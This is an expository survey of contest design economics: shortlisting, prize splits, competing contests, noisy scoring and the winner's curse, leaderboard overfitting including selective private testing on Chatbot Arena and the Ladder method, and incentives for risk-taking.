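Kireyev (2015), in *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests*, studied 181 contests on the platform Tongal in which people proposed advertisements in 140 characters. The average contest attracted 193 entrants and 572 ideas. He used the data to estimate people's costs and abilities, then simulated other rules. Replacing several prizes with one made little difference because the contests were already large. More prize money improved the ideas, mainly because stronger contributors responded, but might not bring in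 many more entrants. A tighter limit on ideas per person attracted more people but lowered the quality of the best idea, because it held back the strongest contributors.

Who enters depends on more than ability. In a laboratory experiment, *Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?* (2007), Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had 40 women and 40 men add up numbers in groups of two women and two men. Participants could choose to earn 50 cents for each correct answer, or $2 for each if they did best in their group and nothing otherwise. Women and men did equally well at the task, but 73 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women chose winner-takes-all. Some of the best women chose not to compete, while some of the weakest men did. An organiser who relies on people to select themselves can therefore miss some of the best entrants.

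### Shortlists

An organiser can instead choose who takes part. Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an organiser who can see everyone's ability, admits only the strongest few, and announces the ability of the best person left out. If each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last, a single prize is best. With a large pool, admitting exactly two people produces the best top entry, a third better than in an open contest.

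In the running example, shortlisting two of four people raises the average best entry from 37.5 to 41.7 points, and shortlisting two of 100 raises it from 49.5 to 65.4. The two finalists know they face somebody strong, so neither can win with a modest effort. Total effort is the same for a shortlist of any size, because the finalists' extra work exactly replaces the work of the people left out.

A year earlier, in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, the same researchers (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumed that finalists learn only that they are on the shortlist. They again found that two finalists and one prize produce the best top entry, but here the advantage over an open contest grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of registrants. To maximize total effort, they recommended a shortlist of at most about 32 percent of registrants, with equal prizes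 for every finalist except the one in last place.

Those gains cannot be right for a large field. In the running example, the most skilled person possible would never produce more than 100 points for a $100,000 prize, and an open contest with 100 entrants already gets 49.5, so a shortlist can at most about double the best entry. Total effort also cannot grow in proportion to the number of registrants, contrary to the paper's claim, because entrants won't knowingly spend more than the prize between them. In their later paper, the researchers acknowledge that earlier models of shortlisting, including this one, often do not guarantee an equilibrium.

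A real organiser would also misjudge some people's abilities. In the 2026 paper's simulations, a shortlist of two still beat an open contest when random error made up 40 percent of each ability score. This result assumes that the scores measure the right ability, which is harder to ensure when nobody knows what kind of expertise will solve the problem.

### Contests that compete for entrants

When people can choose between contests, an organiser can try to attract more of them by raising their expected profit, either by offering several prizes or by rewarding effort less sharply. Deng and colleagues show that this doesn't help the organiser when contestants are equally able and each organiser wants the most total effort.

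If one organiser makes a contest more generous, people leave other contests to enter it, and those who remain elsewhere have fewer rivals and earn more. Entrants to the generous contest must earn at least as much as they could elsewhere, or they would leave, so as a group they also keep more of the prize. Since the prize is fixed, the more they keep as profit, the less they spend on effort. Choosing the contest that would draw the most effort from a fixed group is therefore still an equilibrium among organisers. With a lottery contest and its variants, that means a single prize. Deng and colleagues give examples in which the conclusion fails when contestants differ in ability.

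*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) models people with different, privately known skills who each choose one of several all-pay contests. A single prize is still best for an organiser who wants effort, whatever the other organisers do. If the organiser mainly wants as many people as possible above a certain skill to take part, equal prizes for several top finishers are best.

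Larger prizes can also lower the average ability of entrants. *The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) studies a large population choosing between two contests, each with many equal prizes. The most able people prefer the contest with larger prizes because they expect to win one. Their presence raises the standard needed to win, which drives people of middling ability to the other contest. The least able have almost no chance in either, so they split about evenly. An organiser who raises the prizes may therefore gain some strong entrants but lose many decent ones.

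### Open entry or a restricted field

Economists have mostly advised organisers to limit entry, and in some models the ideal number of competitors is two, but organisers have often ignored this advice. In 1418 the builders of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to construct its dome, and chose a plan by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. In 2000 the mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 in prizes for help finding gold at a poorly performing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part and identified 44 productive new targets.

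The case for restricting entry is strongest when the task is routine and effort determines quality. In the lottery contest with 100 equally able entrants, the entrants do $99,000 worth of work in total, of which $990 goes into the winning entry. Judging all the entries also takes work, which Ghosh and Kleinberg leave out of their model.

Open entry is better when the solution could come from any field. In a study of the research platform InnoCentive, cited by Boudreau and colleagues (2011), people were more likely to solve a problem the further it lay from their own field. An organiser who had shortlisted by relevant experience would have excluded many of the winners. Restricting entry also does little good if the people kept out would barely have affected the strongest entrants, or would have made them work harder.

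TopCoder let hundreds of programmers enter each round but divided them into rooms of at most 20, hoping this would keep people from being intimidated. Smaller groups don't by themselves produce more effort from the same budget. If 20 equally able people compete in one lottery contest for $100,000, each puts in $4,750 worth of effort. If they are split into four groups of five, with a $25,000 prize for each group, each person puts in only $4,000 worth, because the smaller prize outweighs the better odds. Dividing the field makes sense if it attracts people who would otherwise stay away, or if it separates strong entrants from weaker ones who would give up against them.

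## Noisy scoring: effort, luck and whether the best entrant wins

A larger field makes an excellent entry more likely, but the organiser still has to recognise it. Noise is random variation in the measured score that does not reflect the quality of the entry. For example, one judge may be stricter than another, or a program may happen to suit the questions in a particular test. Noise only makes an entry look better or worse than it is, whereas the luck covered in the previous section, such as having a brilliant idea, improves the entry itself, and the organiser keeps the improvement.

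### How often the ablest entrant wins

Suppose each score is the entrant's ability plus random noise from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ana's ability is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

| Rivals | Ana's chance of winning | Her chance if she were no better than the rest | Average shock of the luckiest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 34% | 10% | 1.49 |
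| 99 | 8% | 1% | 2.50 |

Ana and her 99 rivals each get one shock, and to win she has to beat the luckiest rival, who scores 2.5 on average. That takes a shock of about 1.5 or more, which happens about 7 percent of the time. Her chance of winning is slightly higher because the luckiest rival sometimes scores below 2.5. She is still about nine times as likely to win as any particular rival, but someone else usually wins.

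With 99 rivals, the winning score averages about 2.5, but the winner's ability averages only 0.08. Before ranking, each score is right on average, but picking the highest favours entrants who were lucky, so the top score usually overstates the winner's ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a public ranking of AI systems by how many of 500 software tasks they complete. Two systems shared the top score of 79.2 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked all 173 systems on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top score was 0.9 percentage points too high. Of the 13 increases in the record during 2025,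 7 were smaller than that. By their method, 13 systems were too close to rank reliably.

A correction like this can also make the estimate too low. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that this can happen with aggressive corrections when there is little data, a lot of noise and a near-tie at the top, which is also when the winner's curse is largest. When one option is clearly best, correcting mostly adds error.

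### When an extreme score is a bad sign

The entrant with the top score usually has the highest expected ability, even if luck inflated the score. If abilities and shocks both follow bell curves and vary equally, an entrant's expected ability is half their score, so it rises with the score.

This can fail if some entrants' scores are noisier than others'. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the entrants and 3 for the other half, and the organiser can't tell the two groups apart. Someone who scores 2 has an expected ability of about 0.78, but someone who scores 4 has an expected ability of about 0.43. Hardly anyone with small shocks scores 4, so a score that high almost always comes from someone with large shocks.

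Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made a similar argument in 2012 about success in general. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes their model, in which early luck snowballs more for some people than for others, and people differ more in this than in merit. The very top performers tend to be those whose luck snowballed most, and the people just below them have the highest expected merit. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the US Billboard music chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit could expect their next single to get no higher than 40th to 45th place, while those who had reached 22nd to 30th place had the best prospects. Although a music chart is a market rather than a contest, a contest organiser who sees an astonishing score also has reason to test it again.

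Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that repeated rounds of selection can first raise and later lower the average skill of the survivors, even when performance is just skill plus noise. This can happen if an entrant's luck carries over from round to round and is occasionally enormous, because the last survivors are then mostly entrants with enormous luck.

### How contest formats compare

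An organiser can reduce noise by having entrants compete more than once. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006), in *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, calculated how often the most able entrant wins under three formats. In the first, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. The second is a knockout. The third is a round-robin, in which everyone plays everyone else and the entrant with the most wins takes the prize. They assumed that everyone tries as hard as possible. The table shows the results when abilities and shocks both follow a bell curve with the same spread.

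| Entrants | Single performance | Knockout | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 37% | 42% | 55% |
| 128 | 22% | 30% | 68% |

In a knockout, one unlucky loss eliminates the best entrant. In a round-robin, that entrant can lose several matches and still finish first, partly because the strongest rivals also beat each other. But with 128 entrants, a round-robin takes 8,128 matches and a knockout takes 127.

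The results also depend on how abilities are distributed. If a few people are far better than everyone else, a larger field can make it easier to pick the ablest, because the best of many people is likely to be far ahead of the second best. In Ryvkin and Ortmann's example of this kind, a single performance picks the ablest of 8 people 46 percent of the time and the ablest of 128 people 69 percent of the time. If abilities are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, the figure for 128 people is only 6 percent, but picking the wrong person then matters little to the organiser because the ablest people are nearly equal.

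### Noise and effort

Noise usually makes people work less, because extra effort is less likely to change the result. Suppose two equally able people compete for $100,000, e units of effort cost 10e² dollars, and each person's score is their effort plus a normally distributed shock. The table shows the equilibrium.

| Standard deviation of the shocks | Effort per person | Cost per person | Average profit per person |
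|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units | 18 units | $3,100 | $46,900 |
| 40 units | 35 units | $12,400 | $37,600 |
| 20.2 units | 70 units | $48,800 | $1,200 |
| No noise | 67 units on average | $50,000 on average | $0 |

Halving the noise doubles effort until the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 20 units. With much less noise than that, steady work is no longer an equilibrium, because competition would push the two people to work so hard that either would do better to nearly give up. Instead, they vary their effort at random, as in the all-pay auction. Uneven effort is more burdensome than steady effort with the same average, so they do less on average than they would with a little noise.

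In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) proved a general version of this for contests with a very large number of equally able people. If each extra unit of work is harder than the last, total output rises as the ranking becomes more accurate, up to a critical point where some people start to drop out. Beyond that point, the work lost from dropouts exceeds the extra work from everyone else, so perfect accuracy produces less output than accuracy at the critical point, even if it costs the organiser nothing. If every unit of work is equally hard, accuracy beyond the critical point makes no difference to output. If each unit is easier than the last, perfect accuracy is best.

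How accurate the ranking should be also depends on the number of prizes. In their model, with rising costs, a single prize is best only if the ranking is almost random, because otherwise too many people would give up. If almost everyone wins a prize, the ranking should be very accurate, because otherwise people would have little reason to work.

These conclusions are about total output. In the two-person example, the better entry averages 80 units when there is no noise, but only 70 when the shocks have a standard deviation of 20.2. An organiser who will use only the best entry should therefore prefer accurate scoring in this example, even though the two people do less work in total under it.

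When people differ in ability, an accurate ranking discourages the weakest, who see no chance of winning, and lets the strongest relax, because a small lead is enough to win. It encourages people in between, whose results are still in doubt. Morgan and colleagues find that the losses at the top and bottom outweigh the gain in the middle. But the people who drop out are the least able, whose loss matters less, so perfect accuracy can be best when differences in ability are moderate. When the differences are very large, perfect accuracy is harmful again, because the ablest people relax so much. The researchers suggest that the Dutch system of admitting students to oversubscribed university courses by a lottery weighted by grades may have made pupils study harder, because grades did not fully decide who got in.

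### What counts as more noise

Higher variance, a common measure of noise, doesn't always mean less effort. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two distributions of shocks between −1 and 1. In the first, shocks near zero are the most common and extreme ones are rare. The second reverses this, so its variance is three times as large.

With two or three entrants, both distributions lead to the same effort. With four or more, the one with the larger variance leads to more effort. If Ana is one of ten entrants and adds 0.01 units of effort, her chance of winning rises by about 0.4 percentage points when extreme shocks are rare and 0.9 points when they are common. A small improvement is more likely to lift her past her rivals when extreme shocks are common because several entrants usually have shocks close to the maximum, whereas the luckiest entrants'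 shocks are further apart when extreme shocks are rare.

Drugov and Ryvkin found the comparison that does settle the matter, which statisticians call the dispersive order. One distribution is more dispersed than another if the gap between any two of its percentiles is at least as large as the corresponding gap in the other. They proved that more dispersed noise reduces effort for every number of entrants and every prize list, and that no weaker condition guarantees this. Neither of the two distributions above is more dispersed than the other:

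| Gap between | Extreme shocks rare | Extreme shocks common |
|---|---|---|
| 40th and 60th percentiles | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| 90th and 99th percentiles | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Doubling every shock makes the noise more dispersed, so it always reduces effort as long as people still work steadily in equilibrium. When an organiser pays only the winner, the upper percentiles of the noise matter more as more people enter.

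### Every extra entry is another draw

When scores are noisy, each extra entry gives the entrant another chance at a lucky score. The average of the best shock among several independent entries rises as follows:

| Entries | Average best shock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

So a contest that is Sybil-proof with accurate scores is no longer Sybil-proof with noisy ones. In the first example, Ana had an 8 percent chance of winning against 99 less able rivals. Her chance would be the same against one less able rival with 99 accounts, who would beat her 92 percent of the time.

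This assumes that each entry gets its own shock. If the organiser runs every program on the same fixed test, exact copies get the same score. The rival would have to submit programs that differ slightly, so that some happen to suit the test. With noisy judges or voters, the rival could submit exact copies, because even identical entries can get different scores.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

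Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. Arena does not pay a prize, but the top places bring publicity.

Some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. One of Meta's models then appeared in second place on the public ranking.

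In a simulation of a developer who tests 20 versions and keeps the best, the top score rose by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper, however, gives about 100 points for 10 versions. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 57 percent of votes against its rival.

The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

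Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and did not reflect its real data. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the best score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage fades as new votes come in. It also said that the two copies' scores were within the margin of error, that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

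The disagreement is partly about whether the gain is real improvement or luck. Choosing the highest scorer partly finds a better model if the versions differ in quality, but if they are identical, the whole gain is luck. Arena is right that a 17-point gap between copies is ordinary noise, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. The scores of the two copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests noise with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

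If Arena pools fresh votes with the old ones, they correct the error only gradually. For example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would remove 40 percent of the error, while using only the fresh votes would remove all of it.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to testing a few versions at a time, such as three. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, applies a "preliminary" label to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately.

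Developers can also tune a model to the voters' tastes. After Llama 4 came out, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the version on the ranking was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues found that using Arena conversations for 70 percent of a model's training examples, instead of none, raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the test used only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it did not show what would happen in the real ranking.

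### Overfitting and the Ladder

An entrant who gets a score after every attempt can use the scores to tune an entry to the test data instead of the task, which is called overfitting. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and Ana submits 100 sets of random answers. She reverses every answer in any set that scores below half, then combines the 100 sets by majority vote. The combined answers score about 60 percent on this test, because each set is now slightly better than chance on these questions, but they would score about 50 percent on new ones.

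Kaggle guards against this by limiting how often people can submit, rounding scores somewhat and, like Netflix, deciding the final ranking on hidden data. The public ranking can still become misleading. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) noted that its possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and proposed a simple alternative. Under their Ladder method, the organiser reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score, so Ana's random attempts would tell her almost nothing.

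The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the possible error by 10 under Kaggle's method but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26 percent. The guarantee covers each entrant's best score so far, not every submission's score.

If the organiser runs the method separately for each team, it also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an entrant with ten accounts makes the organiser use about ten times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggested running the method once for each place in the ranking instead, which doesn't depend on who owns which account.

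The danger seems to have been smaller in practice than in theory. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to the submissions from a Kaggle contest, its ranking was close to Kaggle's, and they found little overfitting in either case. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle awards the prize using hidden data, so people have little reason to attack the public ranking. These studies are weaker evidence about rankings like Arena's, where a developer can choose which result to publish.

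### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is more test data, but under Xu and colleagues' rule, the winner's advantage from luck falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the 0.9-point error on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500, and cutting it to 0.1 points would take about 40,500. The organiser has to write these tasks and run every entry on them.

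Hidden tests reduce overfitting but not luck, so a winner's score on one still overstates the entry's true quality on average. They also use data that the organiser could have shared with entrants, and each reuse of a test reveals a little more about it.

Limiting entries per person gives each entrant fewer chances to win by luck, as long as people can't easily open several accounts. But it also restricts people who have several good ideas, as in the simulations of advertising contests in the previous section.

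A required margin, like those on Bittensor's subnets, protects the leader from challengers who score slightly higher by luck. Suppose the organiser knows the leader's true quality exactly, each attempt's score includes a standard normal shock, and the margin is 2 units. An equally good challenger succeeds on 2.3 percent of attempts. With a fresh shock each time, the chance of at least one success is 37 percent in 20 attempts and 90 percent in 100. The margin therefore has to grow with the number of attempts. It can also block real improvements, since a challenger who is a full unit better than the leader succeeds on only 16 percent of attempts.

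Retesting the finalists often makes better use of a limited budget. Suppose Ana again has ability 1 and her 99 rivals have ability 0.

| Method | Total tests | Ana's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Test everyone once | 100 | 8% |
| Test everyone twice and average | 200 | 16% |
| Test everyone once, then retest the top 10 ten times each | 200 | 35% |
| Test everyone once, then retest the top 20 ten times each | 300 | 49% |

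The organiser must use only the new scores to choose among the finalists, because the luck that got people onto the shortlist also inflated their old scores. Retesting takes extra time and needs fresh questions or judges. It also can't help someone who missed the shortlist through bad luck. Ana misses a shortlist of ten 62 percent of the time, so most of the remaining mistakes happen before the retest.

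## Risk-taking to reach first place

Entrants can often choose how much to leave to chance, for instance by building an untested design instead of a proven one. A single prize encourages the untested design because only the best score earns anything. Someone who expects to fall just short loses nothing by doing much worse, but could win the prize by doing better. Economists call a reward convex if it rises faster near the top than near the bottom.

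Suppose Ana has nine rivals in a $100,000 contest, and each will score 10. She can write a safe program that scores 9, which never wins, or a risky one that scores 20 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky program scores only 5 on average, but it wins 25 percent of the time, so it earns her an average of $25,000. If the prize were split in proportion to scores, the safe program would earn her about $9,100 and the risky one about $4,500 on average. If her safe program scored 11 instead of 9, she would win for certain and have no reason to gamble.

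### When everyone can gamble

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) analyses contests in which every contestant can choose any gamble with a fixed average score and no chance of scoring below zero. Suppose Ana and three rivals compete for one prize, and each can average 9 points. If all four score 9 for certain, each wins a quarter of the time. If Ana instead takes a 90 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 10 percent chance of scoring 0, she wins 90 percent of the time. So it is not an equilibrium for all four to play safe.

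In equilibrium, a contestant's chance of winning must be proportional to their score. If some scores gave a better chance per point than others, everyone would choose gambles that landed on those scores. With four contestants who average 9 points, a score of x wins with probability x/36, and nobody scores above 36. The probability of scoring x or less is then the cube root of x/36, as with spending in the all-pay auction. Half of all scores are below 4.5, and about one in five is above 18.

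If the organiser instead splits the money equally among everyone but the last-placed contestant, contestants mainly want to avoid coming last. Scores then range from 0 to 12, and half of them are above 10.5. The average score is 9 under both prize schemes, but the best of the four scores averages 20.6 with one prize and 11.7 with three.

The researchers tested the theory with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a gamble on a screen by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1 percent chance, on scores from 0 to 50. The markers' average score could not exceed 9. The computer then drew a score from each gamble. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups. In five versions of the contest, four students competed for 400 units of experimental money.

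| Prizes, first to last | Predicted standard deviation of scores | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students took more risk when the prizes were more top-heavy, although the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two rows could be due to chance. They gambled less than the theory predicts in the two most top-heavy contests. In theory, the 10 units for last place do not affect risk-taking because every contestant gets at least that much, so paying all the losers the same consolation fee would not discourage gambling.

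Students also took more risk when more of them competed for one large prize. The standard deviation was 6.2 with two students and 9.2 with four. But tripling a two-person contest, so that six students competed for three large prizes, did not increase the standard deviation, contrary to the prediction.

### Choosing effort and risk together

In these models, each contestant's average score is fixed. When contestants also choose how hard to work, they can use risk to avoid work. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants in the noisy tournament choose their risk as well as their effort, and found that they take too much risk and make little effort.

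The previous section's two-person example shows why. When each person's score included a shock with a standard deviation of 20.2 units, both put in 70 units of effort and averaged $1,200 in profit. Suppose Ana switches to an approach with a standard deviation of 80, and her rival sees this before starting work. Extra effort is now less likely to decide the contest, so both cut back to 24 units. Ana still wins half the time, but her average profit rises to about $44,200. If her rival switches too, both put in 18 units and average $46,900 in profit.

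Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. This can produce low risk and high effort, but it does not help an organiser who wants the best entry.

People may not choose risk as strategically as theory assumes. Nieken (2010), in *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments*, ran a two-person laboratory contest in which players chose between smaller and larger random shocks to their output before choosing their effort. They worked less when the shocks were larger, as the theory predicts, but they did not learn to choose the larger shocks. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, show that contestants who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than rational ones and work harder as a result.

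### One prize when contestants choose their own luck

Contestants can often choose among more than two levels of risk. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest for the best locomotive design. One entry, *Cycloped*, was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, had the potential for unprecedented power but could fail spectacularly. The winner, *Rocket*, combined several recent innovations.

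Kim and colleagues let contestants choose their effort and add any fair gamble to it, meaning one that leaves the average result unchanged, as long as the final result cannot be negative. They found that a single prize always draws at least as much effort as any other prize list that pays nothing for last place. This holds whether each extra unit of effort is harder or easier than the last, and also if effort gets harder and then easier, or the reverse.

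The proof uses a "virtual cost", the lowest cost of producing a given random result. Suppose e units of effort again cost 10e² dollars, and Ana wants a program that is equally likely to score 0 or 100. If she tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 100 units of effort, she would spend twice as much on average as she would on a steady 50 units. It is cheaper to put in 50 units and choose a design that is equally likely to double her score or reduce it to zero.

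When each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, contestants work steadily and vary their results through their choice of design. Making results more variable takes no extra effort, so only the average matters. The contest then behaves like an all-pay auction in which every unit of effort is equally hard. In such an auction, all prize lists that pay nothing for last place draw the same total effort. When each extra unit is easier than the last, contestants vary their effort instead of gambling on the design, and the earlier result that one prize is best still applies. Letting contestants choose their risk thus removes the disadvantage of a single prize, which was that it made people work unevenly when uneven work is harder than steady work.

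Effort is easy to calculate when each extra unit costs more than the last. If n contestants each average m points, they share the prize V in proportion to their average scores, so one more point is worth V/(nm) to a contestant. Each works until one more unit of effort costs that much. With four contestants, V = $100,000 and a cost of 10e² for e units of effort, this gives 20e = 25,000/e, or about 35 units each. The table compares this with the earlier results for contestants who cannot gamble.

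| Prizes | Total effort without gambles | Total effort with gambles | Best entry without gambles | Best entry with gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100,000 | 160 | 141 | 73 | 81 |
| $66,667 and $33,333 | 176 | 141 | 68 | 67 |
| Three of $33,333 | 194 | 141 | 57 | 46 |

In this example gambling lowers total effort, because contestants partly replace work with luck. But the saving from steady work matters more when there are more entrants. If ten people compete for a single prize, gambling raises total effort from 182 to 224 units and the best entry from 69 to 118. The contestants are also better off, because they spend a total of $50,000 instead of $100,000.

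In an earlier draft, Kim and colleagues found that an organiser who can set a suitable "stop-loss" limit on gambles can get the most effort the prize could pay for, which is 200 units in the example with four contestants.

The case for a single prize is weaker if taking risks costs money. When effort gets harder, all the prize lists draw the same effort, so a small cost can make one better than another. If riskier designs cost more to develop, a single prize draws the least effort, and equal prizes for everyone except the last-placed contestant draw the most. If reliability costs more, as in manufacturing, a single prize is strictly best. *Distributional Competition* (2026) also considers contestants for whom choosing a random result is costly.

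### Falling behind

The contestants discussed so far make their choices once. When a contest unfolds over time and people can see who is ahead, the person behind has more reason to gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies this with two contestants. The title refers to the long, desperate throw a losing American football team makes at the end of a game.

In Liu's model, a contestant can at each moment quit, make steady progress or try a risky move that may carry them forward or set them back. In the basic version, only the contestant who is ahead can finish the project and win, and this happens at a random time. Liu found that the contestant who is behind always takes the risky move, however bad it is on average, until the gap is so large that they quit. If the trailing contestant made steady progress instead, the leader could do the same, the gap would never close, and the trailing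 contestant would be putting resources into a contest they could not win.

The leader usually avoids risk. But if the risky move is slightly better on average than steady work, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky jump would drive the follower out.

Liu then assumes the follower can also finish the project, but at a lower rate than the leader, and asks how to divide the budget between winner and loser to get the project finished as soon as possible. The answer depends on whether the organiser can afford to keep both people working. Suppose the leader has a 6 percent chance of finishing each week and the follower has a 2 percent chance. Each spends $3,000 a week, and anyone who quits gets nothing.

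- **With a budget of $100,000**, the organiser should split the money almost equally. The contest has an 8 percent chance of ending each week, and each person then gets about $50,000. Each therefore expects about $4,000 a week, which covers the cost, and neither quits.
- **With a budget of $60,000**, an equal split would bring in only $2,400 a week, so the organiser cannot keep both working indefinitely. Giving everything to the winner keeps the follower in the contest for longest.

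The recommendation of a nearly equal split for budgets above $75,000 depends on the assumption that contestants either work or quit. If they could stay in the contest and work less, that split would give them little reason to try.

Researchers often use mutual funds to test whether people who are behind take more risk. Investors move money into top-ranked funds, and managers earn more when they manage more money. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the rest of the year than funds that were ahead. But in 2001 Jeffrey Busse repeated the comparison with daily returns, which measure volatility more accurately than monthly returns, and the effect disappeared.

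Research cited by Fang and colleagues found that the risk of losing their jobs makes fund managers more cautious. This fits the model, in which a penalty for finishing last encourages caution. They also cite evidence that funds took less risk between 2000 and 2008, as new money became less concentrated on the top-ranked funds.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran an experiment in which 657 finance professionals and 432 students made investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they were ranked against others, even if the ranking did not affect their pay. Students who were behind took more risk only when their pay depended on the ranking.

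People may need to know how they are doing before they take risks. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who knew nothing about their peers took significantly less risk under competitive pay than under non-competitive pay. The pattern was different when they learned what their peers were doing.

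Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can separate the risk a lifter takes from the result. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less.

### Whether the winner is the ablest

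When weaker contestants gamble, the result becomes a worse guide to ability. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, model contestants who are strong or weak, know only their own type, and can choose any gamble whose average outcome matches their ability.

Suppose strong contestants average 2 points and weak ones average 1. A weak contestant can copy a strong one's gamble half the time and score zero the other half, which also averages 1 point. A weak contestant can therefore win at least half as often as a strong one, however many contestants there are.

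Weak contestants sometimes do better by conceding, which means competing only with each other and hoping that no strong contestant has entered. Conceding makes sense when strong contestants are far better and the field is small, and the strongest person then always wins. As the field grows, a weak contestant is less likely to face only weak rivals and starts to gamble on beating the strong ones. From then on, each person's chance of winning is proportional to their average score.

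The table shows how often a strong contestant wins a single prize if each entrant is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Entrants | If the ablest always won | Strong contestants average twice as much | Strong contestants average ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 91% |

More entrants make it more likely that somebody strong takes part, but when contestants choose how much risk to take, adding entrants beyond a certain number no longer raises the winner's expected ability. A revised version of *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) contrasts this with a 2010 result by Ryvkin that a larger field always raises the winner's expected ability when contestants do not choose their risk. An organiser should therefore know whether a surprising score came from luck the contestants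 could not control or from a gamble.

A larger field can even produce a worse winner if the extra entrants are weaker on average than the existing ones. Fang and Noe give the example of a company looking for a chief executive. If its internal candidates already compete hard, the company may do better by not considering outsiders, even though one of them might be the best person for the job. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) also concluded that limiting the number or quality of contestants can improve selection.

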